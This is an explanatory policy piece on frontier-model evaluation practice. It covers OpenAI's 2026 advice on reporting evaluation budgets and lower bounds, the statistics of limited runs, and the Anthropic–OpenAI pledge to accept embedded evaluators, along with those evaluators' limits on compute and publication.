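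### What OpenAI wants reports to include

In May 2026, OpenAI published advice on what outside evaluators should report. It recommends that the budget section of a report give the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the time taken and the cost of running the model. Where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts, OpenAI recommends that they also give the expected cost per success.

OpenAI also says that the right budget depends on the claim being tested. To measure what a model can do, evaluators should allow the resources a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, they should give both the same budget. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, because too small a budget understates the danger and too large a one can exaggerate it.

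If performance is still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a lower bound. This is good advice, but a small number of runs may not show whether performance has stopped rising. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and every success comes before 50 million. The curve looks flat after that, but the data are consistent with up to a 26% chance that a new run would succeed between 50 million and 100 million tokens. A report should also present a pass@10 score as a result for ten attempts only.

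The list omits the account's rate limit, the length of the testing window and the number of runs that errors interrupted, all of which the developer controls. Without these details, readers can't tell whether an evaluator who made ten attempts chose that number or was limited to it. OpenAI promises to advise evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and to give them the model's reasoning where they need it, but it makes no commitment about quotas or free computing.

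### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who would work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

Placing evaluators inside the company for months could remove several obstacles. They wouldn't have to fit their work into one week before a release, and they could prepare tests on early versions of a model and repeat them on later ones. With the same tools as employees, they could change the temperature, read token probabilities and inspect failed requests on the server. They could also see how many attempts the company's own teams had made.

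Evaluators working inside a company could still lack enough computing capacity, because they would compete for it with training, product teams and paying customers. The agent example from the section on costs needs more than a trillion tokens for 1,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and working on site doesn't guarantee that capacity. To close the gap, companies would have to reserve computing for the evaluators and give their jobs enough priority to finish before a release decision.

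Embedded evaluators would also depend heavily on the company they were judging. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders who test a model before release need the company's approval to publish, because they work under confidentiality agreements. If the same condition applied to embedded evaluators, the company could withhold their results no matter how many attempts it let them make. At a minimum, they would need the right to publish how many attempts they asked for, how many they were able to make and how many succeeded. These numbers would be of little help to an attacker or a competitor.

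A few evaluators embedded in each company couldn't replace the variety of testers outside. Eight independent organisations tested GPT-5 before or around its release, with specialists in biology, cyber attacks, deception and jailbreaks. Each brought its own prompts and harnesses, and a model that never completes a task with one team's prompt may often complete it with another's. Embedded evaluators could run these groups' tests on the company's servers, with settings and quotas that the groups can't get through the public interface.
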